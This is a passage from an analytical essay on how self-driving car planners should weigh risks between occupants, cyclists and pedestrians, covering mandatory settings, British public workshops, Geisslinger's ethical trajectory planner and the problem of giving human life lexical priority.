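Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had argued a year earlier, against proposals for personal settings, that such settings would leave everyone worse off. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Anna and Ben each own a self-driving car, and their cars regularly meet in traffic. Each car either minimises the total risk or puts its own passenger first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting the passenger first lowers the owner's risk by 2 units and raises the other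 owner's by 5.

| | Ben's car minimises the total | Ben's car puts Ben first |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car minimises the total | Anna 10, Ben 10 | Anna 15, Ben 8 |
| Anna's car puts Anna first | Anna 8, Ben 15 | Anna 13, Ben 13 |

If Ben's car minimises the total, Anna can lower her risk from 10 to 8 by putting herself first. If Ben's car puts Ben first, she can lower it from 15 to 13. She is safer with the selfish setting in both cases, and so is Ben. They therefore both choose it and face 13 units each, when they would have faced 10 if both cars had minimised the total. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm, because Anna can then accept the cooperative setting without worrying that Ben will take advantage of her. On this argument, a mandatory setting doesn't impose someone else's morality on Anna, since it makes her safer by her own standards.

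The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the definition of the cooperative setting, which is the one with the lowest total harm. Any departure from it must add more harm to other people than it spares the owner. So when two similar cars meet equally often on equal terms, both owners are worse off if both use a selfish setting.

One reply is that owners care about other people. If Anna gives Ben's risk more than 40% of the weight she gives her own, the 5 units she would put on him outweigh the 2 she would save, and she chooses the cooperative setting whatever he does. Some people surely care that much about strangers, but the purchase surveys suggest that many don't, at least when they picture themselves dying. Even a few selfish owners would raise the risk for everyone else.

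A more serious difficulty is that road users are not all in the same position. Suppose Ben has no car and walks everywhere. Anna's selfish setting still benefits her by 2 units and harms him by 5, but he has no setting that could harm or spare her. A mandatory rule then protects Ben but leaves Anna worse off, so it can't be justified to her as being for her own good. Someone who drives a very heavy car has a similar complaint, because other people's selfish settings do her little harm. So the argument works best between owners of similar cars and worst for pedestrians, who need the protection most. For them, a mandatory rule has to rely on the fairness argument that people who create a risk should bear it.

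One can also accept the argument and keep part of the knob. The prisoner's dilemma is a reason to forbid settings that shift risk onto others, but not to stop an owner from giving other people extra protection at her own risk. German and European law already have roughly this effect in emergencies, since they forbid ranking people outside the car below its occupants. Anna could turn the knob from equality towards altruism, but not towards favouring herself. Even this would need a limit if she carried passengers, because a parent who chose the altruistic setting would also be choosing it for her children.

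Knobs also have practical problems. Two identical cars might leave a pedestrian different amounts of room, and she can't see how an approaching car is set. Engineers would have to test the planner at every setting. In a robotaxi, the fleet operator would in practice choose the setting, because the passenger doesn't own the car and may be on board for only ten minutes.

### Manufacturers and regulators

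Manufacturers know their systems best and can adjust a weight within weeks when crash data show a problem. But they face the same dilemma as Anna and Ben. A company that advertises cars that protect their buyers first can win customers from one that treats everyone equally, which gives its competitors a reason to follow. Mercedes briefly promised to save "the one in the car" but quickly retreated, which shows that companies are tempted to do this and that bad publicity can sometimes stop them. A less visible preference, such as giving every cyclist 10 cm less room, would probably attract no publicity.

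A regulator can bind all the companies at once, and it has to answer to pedestrians as well as to customers. Bonnefon and his co-authors warn that requiring cars to minimise deaths, even by sacrificing their passengers, could increase deaths overall if it puts people off buying automated cars. In an invented example, a million human-driven cars kill 100 people a year, a million automated cars that put passengers first kill 20, and a million that minimise deaths kill 19. If 59% of owners buy automated cars without the rule, the million cars on the road kill about 53 people a year. If only 21% buy them with the rule, the total rises to 83. In this example, the rule would increase deaths if it put off even one buyer in 80.

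This calculation treats the survey's median ratings as if they were sales. A buyer who refuses the regulated car has to keep driving herself, at a much higher risk of dying, and many people may notice that. Sales in Germany and the rest of the EU, where laws against putting passengers first already exist, should in time provide better evidence than any questionnaire. Still, the example is a good reason to avoid dramatic wording in the law. A law written in terms of when a car may have to kill its passengers is likely to deter far more buyers than one written as a limit on the risk a car may put on people outside, even if the two lead to much the same driving.

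It seems most reasonable for regulators to set the limits, including who may not rank below whom, which characteristics the rule may not use, and how much any group's risk may rise. Manufacturers can then choose weights within those limits and publish them with their reasons. Owners can choose things that mostly affect themselves, such as how gently the car brakes for a red light, and may add protection for others. Regulators would still need to find out which limits the public could accept after having time to think about them.

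### The British workshops

Between December 2025 and March 2026, the British government studied public views of automated vehicles through workshops, a slower method than polling, according to DG Cities' *start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them that a vehicle was safe.

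Before the workshops, 38% of participants thought the "careful and competent" driver standard was a reasonable benchmark and 45% were not sure. Afterwards, 73% thought it reasonable and 17% were not sure. Most people who had come without a view had formed one, which a poll taken at the start would not have shown.

However, the organisers had influenced the result. Many participants first took the phrase to describe an average driver, and supported it only after seeing a chart that showed it as a much higher standard. The report acknowledges that the words alone might have won less support. Presentation can sway people in workshops as much as in surveys, although workshop participants can question what they are shown. One driver in Stirling complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means".

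The participants largely agreed that the government should set the standard, and nobody suggested leaving it to private companies. When asked which single kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety results. Participants openly distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers.

The answers also depended on who took part. Most drivers in every location thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A panel of only drivers would have given the government a much more favourable view of British driving. The sample was small and unrepresentative, as the report says, so it can show that such differences exist but not how common each view is nationally.

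Workshop participants were not asked whose risk a car should reduce first. Drivers in Leicester mentioned that a self-driving vehicle would have to "manage moral decisions", but the sessions were not designed to work out how. The department published the findings on 17 June 2026, the same day as the draft safety principles. It opened a consultation on the draft to anyone, regardless of technical knowledge.

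The draft doesn't say how large an increase in one group's risk is "disproportionate", and the same method would suit that question. Organisers could show cyclists, drivers and people who only walk the same table of passing distances, let them question an engineer, and ask each group what increase it could accept and why. If the cyclists would accept a rise from 15 units to 16 but not to 20, and the drivers could see why, a regulator would have a starting number and reasons to publish with it.

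## Turn "protect both" into a rule the car can follow

Draft Principle 6 in the British consultation paper *Automated vehicles* includes "seeking to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users". A planner can minimise only one number at a time, and this principle involves at least two, because the path that is safest for the occupants is often not the safest for a nearby cyclist. Someone has to decide how to combine their risks.

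Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways. The invented figures below give each person's expected harm in millionths.

| Option | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

Option A is safest for the occupant and option B is safest for the cyclist, so no option minimises both risks. A designer therefore needs an aggregation rule, a method for combining several people's risks into one ranking of the options. Of three common rules, minimising the total risk leads to A, minimising the largest individual risk leads to B, and equalising the risks leads to C.

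C is hard to defend because it is worse than B for both people. The occupant bears 2 more units and the cyclist 1 more, and the only gain is equality. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives a more extreme example. In the first option, two people are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm. In the second, one of them has a 10% chance of a slight injury. A rule based only on equality would choose the first.

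An obvious fix is to forbid any option that makes someone worse off without helping anyone else. This removes C but can't choose between A and B, since B puts 4 more units on the occupant than A does, and A puts 3 more on the cyclist than B does. Comparing each option with how people drive now can help the rule choose. If human drivers typically put 6 units on the occupant and 8 on the cyclist, B improves on that for both people, but A does not. If they put 4 and 7, both A and B make somebody worse off. The limit on "disproportionate" increases in Principle 6 also needs such a baseline before anyone can apply it.

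Weights settle the choice. Moving from A to B lowers the cyclist's risk by 3 units and raises the occupant's by 4, so it reduces the weighted total if the cyclist's risk counts for more than 4/3 of the occupant's. With a weight of 1.5 on the cyclist's risk, A scores 14.5 and B scores 14. No positive weights would select C. A real planner compares far more than three options, but the weight still sets the rate at which the car may exchange one person's risk for another's.

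### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm that gives priority to the worst-off person. It draws on John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Leben's algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action and picks the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. If two actions tie, it compares the next worst-off.

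This procedure selects B from the table, where nobody bears more than 6 units of expected harm. A fourth option that put 2 units on the occupant and 6 on the cyclist would tie with B on harm to the worst-off person. The second comparison would then select the new option, because the occupant would be better off.

The argument for B is that someone who might be the cyclist would want to limit the worst that could happen to her. The economist John Harsanyi drew the opposite conclusion from a similar thought experiment. Someone with an equal chance of being either person would expect 5 units under A and 5.5 under B, so she would choose A. Harsanyi's reasoning seems stronger for risks this small, which people run thousands of times. But it depends on people changing places, and someone who never travels by car never does.

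The smallest maximum also ignores how many people are at risk. If one option puts 6 units on one person and none on ten others, and another puts 5 units on all eleven, the rule selects the second, with a total of 55 units instead of 6. Geisslinger mentions the criticism that the principle gives too much weight to the worst-off, and this seems to be the clearest case of it. (Leben later served as one of the examiners of Geisslinger's dissertation.)

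### When two options tie

Comparing people from the worst-off upwards produces a tie if one option puts 5 units of risk on the occupant and 6 on the cyclist, and the other does the reverse. A lottery between the two options gives each person an equal chance of the lower risk. A fixed tie-break such as "keep left" would be simpler, but every car in the fleet would then put the extra risk on people on the left side of the road, where cyclists ride in Britain.

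Geisslinger rejected random choice, arguing that a car might then pass over the trajectory it calculated to be best, which would be harder to justify than following it. That is a good reason not to choose randomly between clearly unequal options, but it doesn't apply to an exact tie, where no trajectory is best.

However, calculated risks almost never match exactly, so the designer has to specify how close counts as a tie. If the estimates are only accurate to within 10%, totals of 10 for A and 11 for B might count as a tie. Tossing a coin between them would give the cyclist an average of 7.5 units, well above the 6 she would bear under B, so a generous definition of a tie can shift a lot of risk. A car that plans ten times a second and tosses a coin each time would also keep switching between two paths, so it has to toss once and keep the result until it has passed.

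### How the 2023 planner combines five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues start from the view that no single principle is enough. Their planner, which they published in its final form in 2023, estimates harm, limits risk and picks the best-scoring of many candidate trajectories, as earlier sections described.

A neural network predicts where each other road user will be, as a probability distribution around their most likely path. The chance of a collision with that road user at any given moment is roughly the share of the distribution that falls within the area the car's body would occupy.

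Of the planner's four validity levels, the lowest contains trajectories that the car physically can't drive, followed by those that would hit something on its predicted path, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and finally the valid ones. That maximum is one of the five principles. The other four determine the cost of risk:

- **Bayes principle:** the average of everyone's risks, which ranks options in the same order as the total.
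- **Equality principle:** the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **Maximin principle:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ (gamma) of at least 1.
- **Responsibility principle:** a deduction for road users who are responsible for the danger.

The planner combines them in a weighted sum:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility deduction

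If the greatest possible harm is the same in A, B and C and nobody is responsible for the danger, the last two terms of the sum do not affect the choice. The average risks are 5, 5.5 and 7, and the differences are 8, 1 and 0. If average risk and equality have the same weight, the sum is 13 for A, 6.5 for B and 7 for C, so the planner selects B. It selects A if the equality weight is less than 1/14 of the Bayes weight, and C if it is more than 1.5 times the Bayes weight. Mixing the principles therefore avoids their separate mistakes only if the weights are between these limits. The formula does not rule out an option that is worse for everyone.

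The responsibility term weights each person's risk. Each person has a value r between 0 and 1 (never quite 1), and the planner removes that share of their risk from the Bayes term. To find r, the planner works out the area each road user could physically and lawfully reach. If a cyclist could cause a collision only by leaving her lawful area, such as by running a red light, she counts as responsible for avoiding it. Drivers also get a small r whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. If the occupant of the self-driving car has an r above 0.25, the cyclist's risk gets more than 4/3 the weight of the occupant's, and a planner using only the Bayes and responsibility terms would move from A to B.

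A small error in the size of the deduction can reverse the moral principle behind it. In the 2022 text of Geisslinger and colleagues, the Bayes term is an average but the deduction is a plain sum. With ten people in the scene, each person's risk enters the average at a tenth of its value, so anyone with an r above 0.1 gets a negative weight. The two terms together would then reward the car for endangering that person, which Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly meant to prevent. Geisslinger's dissertation warns of this and fixes it by dividing the deduction by the number of people. The mistake may never have been in the software.

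### What the simulations found

The 2,000 scenarios in the original test came from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. The researchers compared their planner with the selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from a survey and added versions that each followed a single principle.

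The table gives the results of this later run. Each figure is the total estimated harm across all simulated crashes, so 15 means roughly 15 expected deaths or serious injuries. Geisslinger reports harm to all other road users and, within that group, to vulnerable road users. The figures for other vehicles are the difference between the two.

| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
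|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

The combined planner caused 56% less harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish one, and 6% more to the car's own occupants. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the car. But most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, where harm rose by 1.07, or a third, compared with 0.51 for the car. Principle 6 should make a regulator examine an increase that large for one group, although it would be fairer to compare the planner with human drivers, whom the simulation doesn't include.

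Compared with the Bayes version, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by only 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, given how few crashes there were. The results are good evidence for counting other people's risks at all, but weak evidence for this particular mixture of principles, since minimising total harm did about as well.

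Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but left the car much worse off. Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it avoids the worst possible crash even when a less severe one is far more likely.

The cap on risk had a larger effect than the mixture. With a maximum acceptable risk of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00. In a separate example on a rural road, a car without a cap overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, because its cost function traded off danger against lost time. With a cap of one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter. The cap works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. Geisslinger found that with a horizon of one second instead of two, the car couldn't properly assess the risk of overtaking.

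A stricter cap is not always safer. Tightening it from one in 100,000 to one in a million raised the total from 12.00 to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulation, where other vehicles never react, so a car that slows down or stops for safety can cause a crash. On a real road, the driver behind would usually brake.

### Who chose the weights

The 2023 paper calls for social consensus on the weights. Geisslinger tried to estimate them with an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Participants answered nine questions about two people other than themselves, a setup meant to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance.

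In one example, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unhurt. The second gives the first person a 70% chance of harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest harm, 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both. The second option is better on equality and the first is better on maximin, so anyone who picks the first must give maximin more weight than equality. Nine such choices narrow down each participant's weights.

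Geisslinger removed participants who had clicked through too quickly, which left 247 of the 273. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to the Bayes principle, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. With those weights for average risk and equality, the planner again selects B from A, B and C. For 80.6% of participants, a single set of weights could explain all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is quite good evidence that people think in something like these terms.

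It is much weaker evidence for the numbers themselves. About 80% of participants were men, most were in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented. Most found the survey through LinkedIn or the researchers' article. They also disagreed widely, especially about maximin. Geisslinger acknowledges that averaging such views produces a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept.

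The survey and the planner also measure harm on different scales. The example question uses the harm values unchanged, so the greatest harms in the two options are 0.6 and 1.0, a difference of 0.4. The planner raises harm to the power γ, which Geisslinger chose to bring the maximin term into the same range as the other terms. If γ were 10, the same two harms would become 0.006 and 1, while harms of 0.2 and 0.3 would both be almost zero. A 35% weight therefore has a different effect in the planner than in the survey. The choice of γ strongly affects how much the worst-off person counts, but no participant was asked about it.

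### What the simulations leave out

The simulation could not test the responsibility principle because the other road users don't react. The principle is partly meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, and the simulated road users can't learn to do this. The hand-made scenarios are also unusually dangerous by design, so the harm totals don't predict harm on ordinary roads. In a 2023 competition based on CommonRoad, the winning planners solved only 36% and 50% of the scenarios in the two phases.

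The risk estimates cover uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether the car has perceived them correctly. The second kind of error was the serious one in the Tempe crash, where the software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. The planner also leaves out collisions between other road users, so if the car squeezes past a van and the van swerves into a cyclist, the cyclist's injury isn't counted.

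Averaging risk can also make the car more likely to overtake when uninvolved people are nearby. Suppose that overtaking puts a total of 10 units of risk on the car's occupant and a cyclist. The average is 5 if they are the only people in the scene, but it drops to 0.5 if the sensors also detect 18 pedestrians who are in no danger. The ranking of trajectories by average risk stays the same, but the planner adds the average to a penalty for lost time, which does not shrink, so saving time counts for more. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of people so that their weights work in scenes of any size, but a total would be safer when the planner weighs risk against time. A cap would limit the damage in either case.

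It is also unclear how the planner would perform in a real car. *Autonomous driving* (2023), a statement by the Technical University of Munich, announced road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR, but Geisslinger's dissertation contains only simulations. His prototype needed 145% more computing time than the standard planner. Almost all of the extra time went on estimating risks. Combining them according to the ethical principles took only about 0.1% of it, so speed is not a reason to prefer a crude rule for combining risks to a careful one.

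### Risk from each road user's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the 2023 planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through the driver's blind spot and then pulls in front of it. Even if the car has correctly calculated that the gap is safe, the other driver did not see it approaching and may well feel endangered.

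Their 2026 planner therefore estimates two risks for each encounter. The first is based on the car's uncertainty about the other person's next move, and the second is based on that person's likely uncertainty about the car's next move. An "egoistic" version minimises the first risk, an "altruistic" version minimises the second, and a "collective" version minimises their average.

Their criticism that the 2023 planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt road users seems unfair, because its harm formula gives a cyclist and a driver different harm from the same crash. Their other criticism, that the planner ignores differences in what road users know, is correct and more original.

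This knowledge changed how the car merged into a line of traffic. When the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap behind the first vehicle. When they assumed more uncertainty, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second. Consideration for others didn't always make the car more cautious. Principle 5 of the British draft, on predictable behaviour and clear signals, has a similar aim but involves no calculation, since a car that shows its intentions leaves other people less uncertain.

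The collective version lowered the risk to others by more than it raised the risk to the car. It also did at least as well as the egoistic version on every measure of overall risk. The altruistic version did worst because it put so much risk on the car. Most of this evidence comes from T-junctions, which account for 547 of the 683 scenarios.

The second risk is still the car's estimate of what someone else knows. A driver who hasn't noticed the car probably feels safe, although the planner may assign her a high risk. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid surprising her, but calling that risk her own view of the danger would be misleading.

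The extra perspectives don't remove the need for an aggregation rule either. If the occupant and cyclist columns contained the two risks in this model, the egoistic version would select A and the altruistic version B. The collective version would select A, because the smallest average is also the smallest total. Someone who thinks 9 units is too much for the cyclist would still have to add a weight or a cap.

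### Later planners and the dispute over principles

Some later work keeps the basic design and improves its inputs. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) uses a better network to predict other road users' paths, which should make the collision probabilities more accurate. But even a perfect forecast of the risks in A, B and C would not determine which one the car should choose. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) builds ethical considerations into a system that learns by trial and error.

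Others doubt that the principles should be combined in one sum. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the planner in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly conflict in certain scenarios.

The principles do conflict, as the choice between B and C shows, but Geisslinger treats that conflict as the reason to combine them. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but when two principles disagree, the weights alone determine which prevails, and the principles no longer justify the result. The complaint about context also has some force in the case of maximin. Rawls proposed maximin for a society's basic institutions, which affect people's prospects over a whole life, but the planner applies it to the worst injury in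 a single encounter and ignores how likely that injury is.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes evaluating trajectories by how well they fit human reasons. A cyclist's reason for wanting more room may be easier to discuss than a weight of 0.35, but a planner would still need a way to rank her reason against the passenger's. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, Kirchmair and Paulo argue in a later book that "we the people have to decide".

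### A version with the gaps filled in

For the cyclist example, a designer could replace "minimise risk to both" with three instructions:

1. Reject any path that puts more than 8 units on anyone, as long as another path stays within that limit.
2. Among the remaining paths, choose the smallest total after multiplying the cyclist's risk by 1.5.
3. If two totals are within 5% of each other, choose the path with the lower highest risk. If they still tie, draw lots once and keep to the result.

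All the numbers are invented, but the rule now selects B. The cap removes A, and B's score of 14 is lower than C's 17.5. The rule has no equality term because the cap and the weight already protect the cyclist, and neither can make the car choose C over B.

On a wet day, every figure in the table might double. Every path past the cyclist would then exceed the cap, so the car would wait behind her if that was safe enough. If a lorry closing in from behind made waiting more dangerous than any of the three paths, the first instruction would no longer exclude any of them. The weighted totals would be 29 for A, 28 for B and 35 for C. A and B are within 5% of each other, so the third instruction would apply, and the car would take B because its highest risk is 12 units, compared with 18 for A.

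## Turn "human life first" into a rule the car can follow

German law ranks human life above every other legally protected interest, and few people would object when the alternative is minor property damage. Philosophers call this kind of ordering lexical priority because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. A planner that follows this rule compares paths by their danger to life, and considers property, time and comfort only if that danger is exactly equal.

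The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay equal a death. But it doesn't select a path when every path endangers somebody, and even a slight difference in danger to life between paths overrides every other consideration.

### When every path endangers someone

In the earlier example of a pedestrian at night, the car could brake in its lane, with a 3.0% risk of killing the pedestrian, or swerve into a tree, with a 4.1% risk of killing the passenger. "Human life first" allows the car to damage the tree, but the car must still choose which person to put at risk. To make that choice, the planner needs weights and an aggregation rule, as the previous section explained.

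If nobody notices this gap, property damage can determine who gets hurt, even though it was supposed to be the lowest priority. Suppose a programmer implements the priority as a check on whether a path endangers a life. Both paths do, so the check ends in a tie and the planner compares property damage instead. Hitting a tree damages the car more than hitting a pedestrian does, so the car stays in its lane. That happens to be the path with the lower risk of death, but the planner would select it even if the pedestrian's risk were 30%.

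### Why the car stays parked

Suppose each manoeuvre carries a 3 in a billion risk of death at normal speed, a 1 in a billion risk at half speed, and no risk if the car stays parked. Under lexical priority, the car must choose half speed over normal speed and parking over both, no matter how many people want to get to work. Read literally, the British draft's aim of "seeking to minimise risk" would have the same result.

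At every moment of a trip, stopping somewhere quiet would probably be a little safer than going on. A defender might reply that a parked self-driving car isn't safe, because its passenger will drive herself instead and may do it worse. That is a good argument for putting a fleet on the road, but it doesn't help the planner once the trip has started.

If a programmer expresses the priority by giving a death an infinite penalty, the car's planner can't distinguish a tiny risk of death from a near-certain one. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) illustrates the problem with a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second 1% and the third 1 in 100 million. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the calculation treats the drugs as equally bad.

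The usual fix is to give each option two numbers, one for expected deaths and one for everything else, and to compare the second only if the first is tied. The doctor then picks the third drug. But as Smith points out, this method also forbids a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, since the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone and the headache has none. A self-driving car that followed this method would stay parked for the same reason.

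### The argument from two skiers

Philosophers have argued about this difficulty mostly for absolute moral prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply such a prohibition when nobody knows whether an action will break it. If the prohibition forbids any risk of a violation, almost every action is wrong. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies, and a car could accept a 99% chance of killing someone if that saved enough time. The third way is to set a threshold of risk and let other values count only below it.

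*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, 2006) presents the best-known case against thresholds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes in detail. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and he can't tell whether the skiers know they will set off an avalanche.

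Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of innocence, and each skier independently has a 6% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so he may not shoot both. It would be strange to say that he may shoot both with two bullets but not with one that passes through both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. On their view, neither skier has a complaint because neither faces more than a 6% chance of being killed while innocent, so the marksman may shoot both. The same reasoning is natural for traffic, since a car that passes 1,000 different pedestrians puts only a tiny risk on each of them, even if the total risk is considerable.

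Huemer objects that the individual version can forbid an action while allowing a much worse one. He imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by launching a missile at a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10%, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A car with a limit of 1 in 10 million per person could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If one path exposes a single pedestrian to a risk of 1.01 in 10 million and another exposes each of 40 people at a bus stop to a risk of 0.99 in 10 million, the car would have to take the second path, although its total risk is about 39 times as high.

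The individual version also fails to protect people who face the same risk repeatedly. The car's passenger is present for every manoeuvre of the trip, and a cyclist who rides to work along a busy robotaxi route may meet the fleet a thousand times a year. So the reply works reasonably well only for strangers who meet the car once.

Another option is to limit the absolute rule to intentional killing. Passing a cyclist isn't an attempt to hurt her, so the rule would never require the car to stay parked. But it also wouldn't cover accidents, which are the problem here. Huemer doubts that the limited rule works even for deliberate harm, because someone may intend to harm a person without being sure whether that person is innocent.

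### A limit for each manoeuvre

Engineers may still want a threshold because it is easy to program. The planner would treat any risk of death below, say, 1 in 10 million as zero, and then choose by time and comfort. With that threshold, the car in the parking example would drive at normal speed.

Suppose a 100-mile trip involves 1,000 manoeuvres, each with a risk just under the limit. The risk for the whole trip is then almost 1 in 10,000. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so an ordinary trip of that length carries a risk of about 1 in a million. A limit that sounds very strict would therefore allow a car to be about 100 times as dangerous as human drivers.

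The car would also have no reason to stay well below the limit. If it could perform each manoeuvre with a risk of 1 in 100 million, or save half a second by accepting a risk of 9 in 100 million, it would treat both risks as zero and take the faster option every time. Over the trip, it would save about eight minutes and add a risk of 8 in 100,000.

The result even depends on how the programmer divides up the danger. In Martin Smith's example, someone offers a friend one of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and the threshold for disregarding a risk is 1 in 5 million. If "the friend takes a poisoned pill" counts as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, so the rule forbids the offer. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so all ten are disregarded. A planner has the same problem if it checks the risk from each pedestrian,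 or in each tenth of a second, separately against the threshold.

His solution is to call a risk negligible if the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. This may help philosophers keep lexical priority consistent, but it seems hard to use on the road. A child running out between parked cars is a normal event. Engineers also have no agreed scale of abnormality, though they do have collision counts.

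The number is also hard to defend. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why an action should be completely acceptable at a 27% chance of breaking a promise and strictly forbidden at 28%. He then derives a threshold from the rational-choice principle that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In his simplest case the threshold is 50%, but a driving rule that forbade an action only once it had a 50% chance of killing someone would be useless.

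### A budget for the whole trip

If the risks add up over a trip, the obvious fix is to limit their total. A designer could set a limit of 1 in a million for the 100-mile trip, an average of 1 in a billion per manoeuvre. The car could take more risk at a difficult junction if it took less elsewhere.

A budget prevents the accumulation, but it makes the car's behaviour depend on its past. A cyclist near the end of the route would get more room if the car had used up most of its budget than if the roads had been quiet. Huemer makes a similar objection using juries. If each jury had a limited lifetime risk of convicting innocent people, a defendant's chances would depend on how many doubtful convictions his jurors had already voted for.

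Using up a budget as the trip goes along can also waste it. Suppose the car has 5 billionths left and comes to a slow scooter. Overtaking would add 4 billionths and save 4 seconds. Later, turning through a gap in traffic would add 3 billionths and save 30 seconds. A car that takes every option that fits the budget overtakes the scooter and then has too little left for the turn. If the car instead accepted each extra billionth only when it saved at least 2 seconds, it would stay behind the scooter and take the turn, saving more time at less risk.

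In general, a car saves the most time within a fixed risk budget by using the same exchange rate between time and risk throughout the trip. Using the budget well therefore amounts to giving risk a finite weight against time, so the designer might as well start with that weight.

The budget also can't limit a whole fleet's chance of ever killing anybody, because a million trips at a risk of 1 in a million each can be expected to cause one death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of rule is unworkable for institutions generally. Any large court system, for example, will convict some innocent people. The encyclopedia quotes Sven Ove Hansson's alternative, that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A fleet's operator could aim to meet that condition, although somebody would still have to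 establish whether the cyclist on the commuter route benefits. Budgets seem most useful for checking the finished system, for instance by comparing its deaths per million trips with the number the company promised.

### A finite weight and what is reasonably practicable

Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. If avoiding a certain death has a large but finite weight W, avoiding a risk p of death has a weight of p × W. The car can then move, because a small enough risk counts for less than making the trip.

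The table applies this to the 100-mile trip. The trip takes 2 hours at normal speed, with a risk of 3 in a million, and 4 hours at half speed, with a risk of 1 in a million. Cancelling it counts as 10 hours lost. Each entry is the time plus the risk multiplied by the weight, and the car takes the option with the lowest total in each column.

| Option | 0.71 million hours per death | 2.13 million hours per death | 10 million hours per death |
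|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 4.1 | 8.4 | 32 |
| Half speed | 4.7 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Stay parked | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first weight is the official American value of $14.2 million per death divided by $20 for an hour of a passenger's time. With this weight, the car drives normally. A weight above 1 million hours per death makes the car slow down, and one above 6 million keeps it parked. A designer who chooses a very large weight to be safe may therefore restore lexical priority without noticing.

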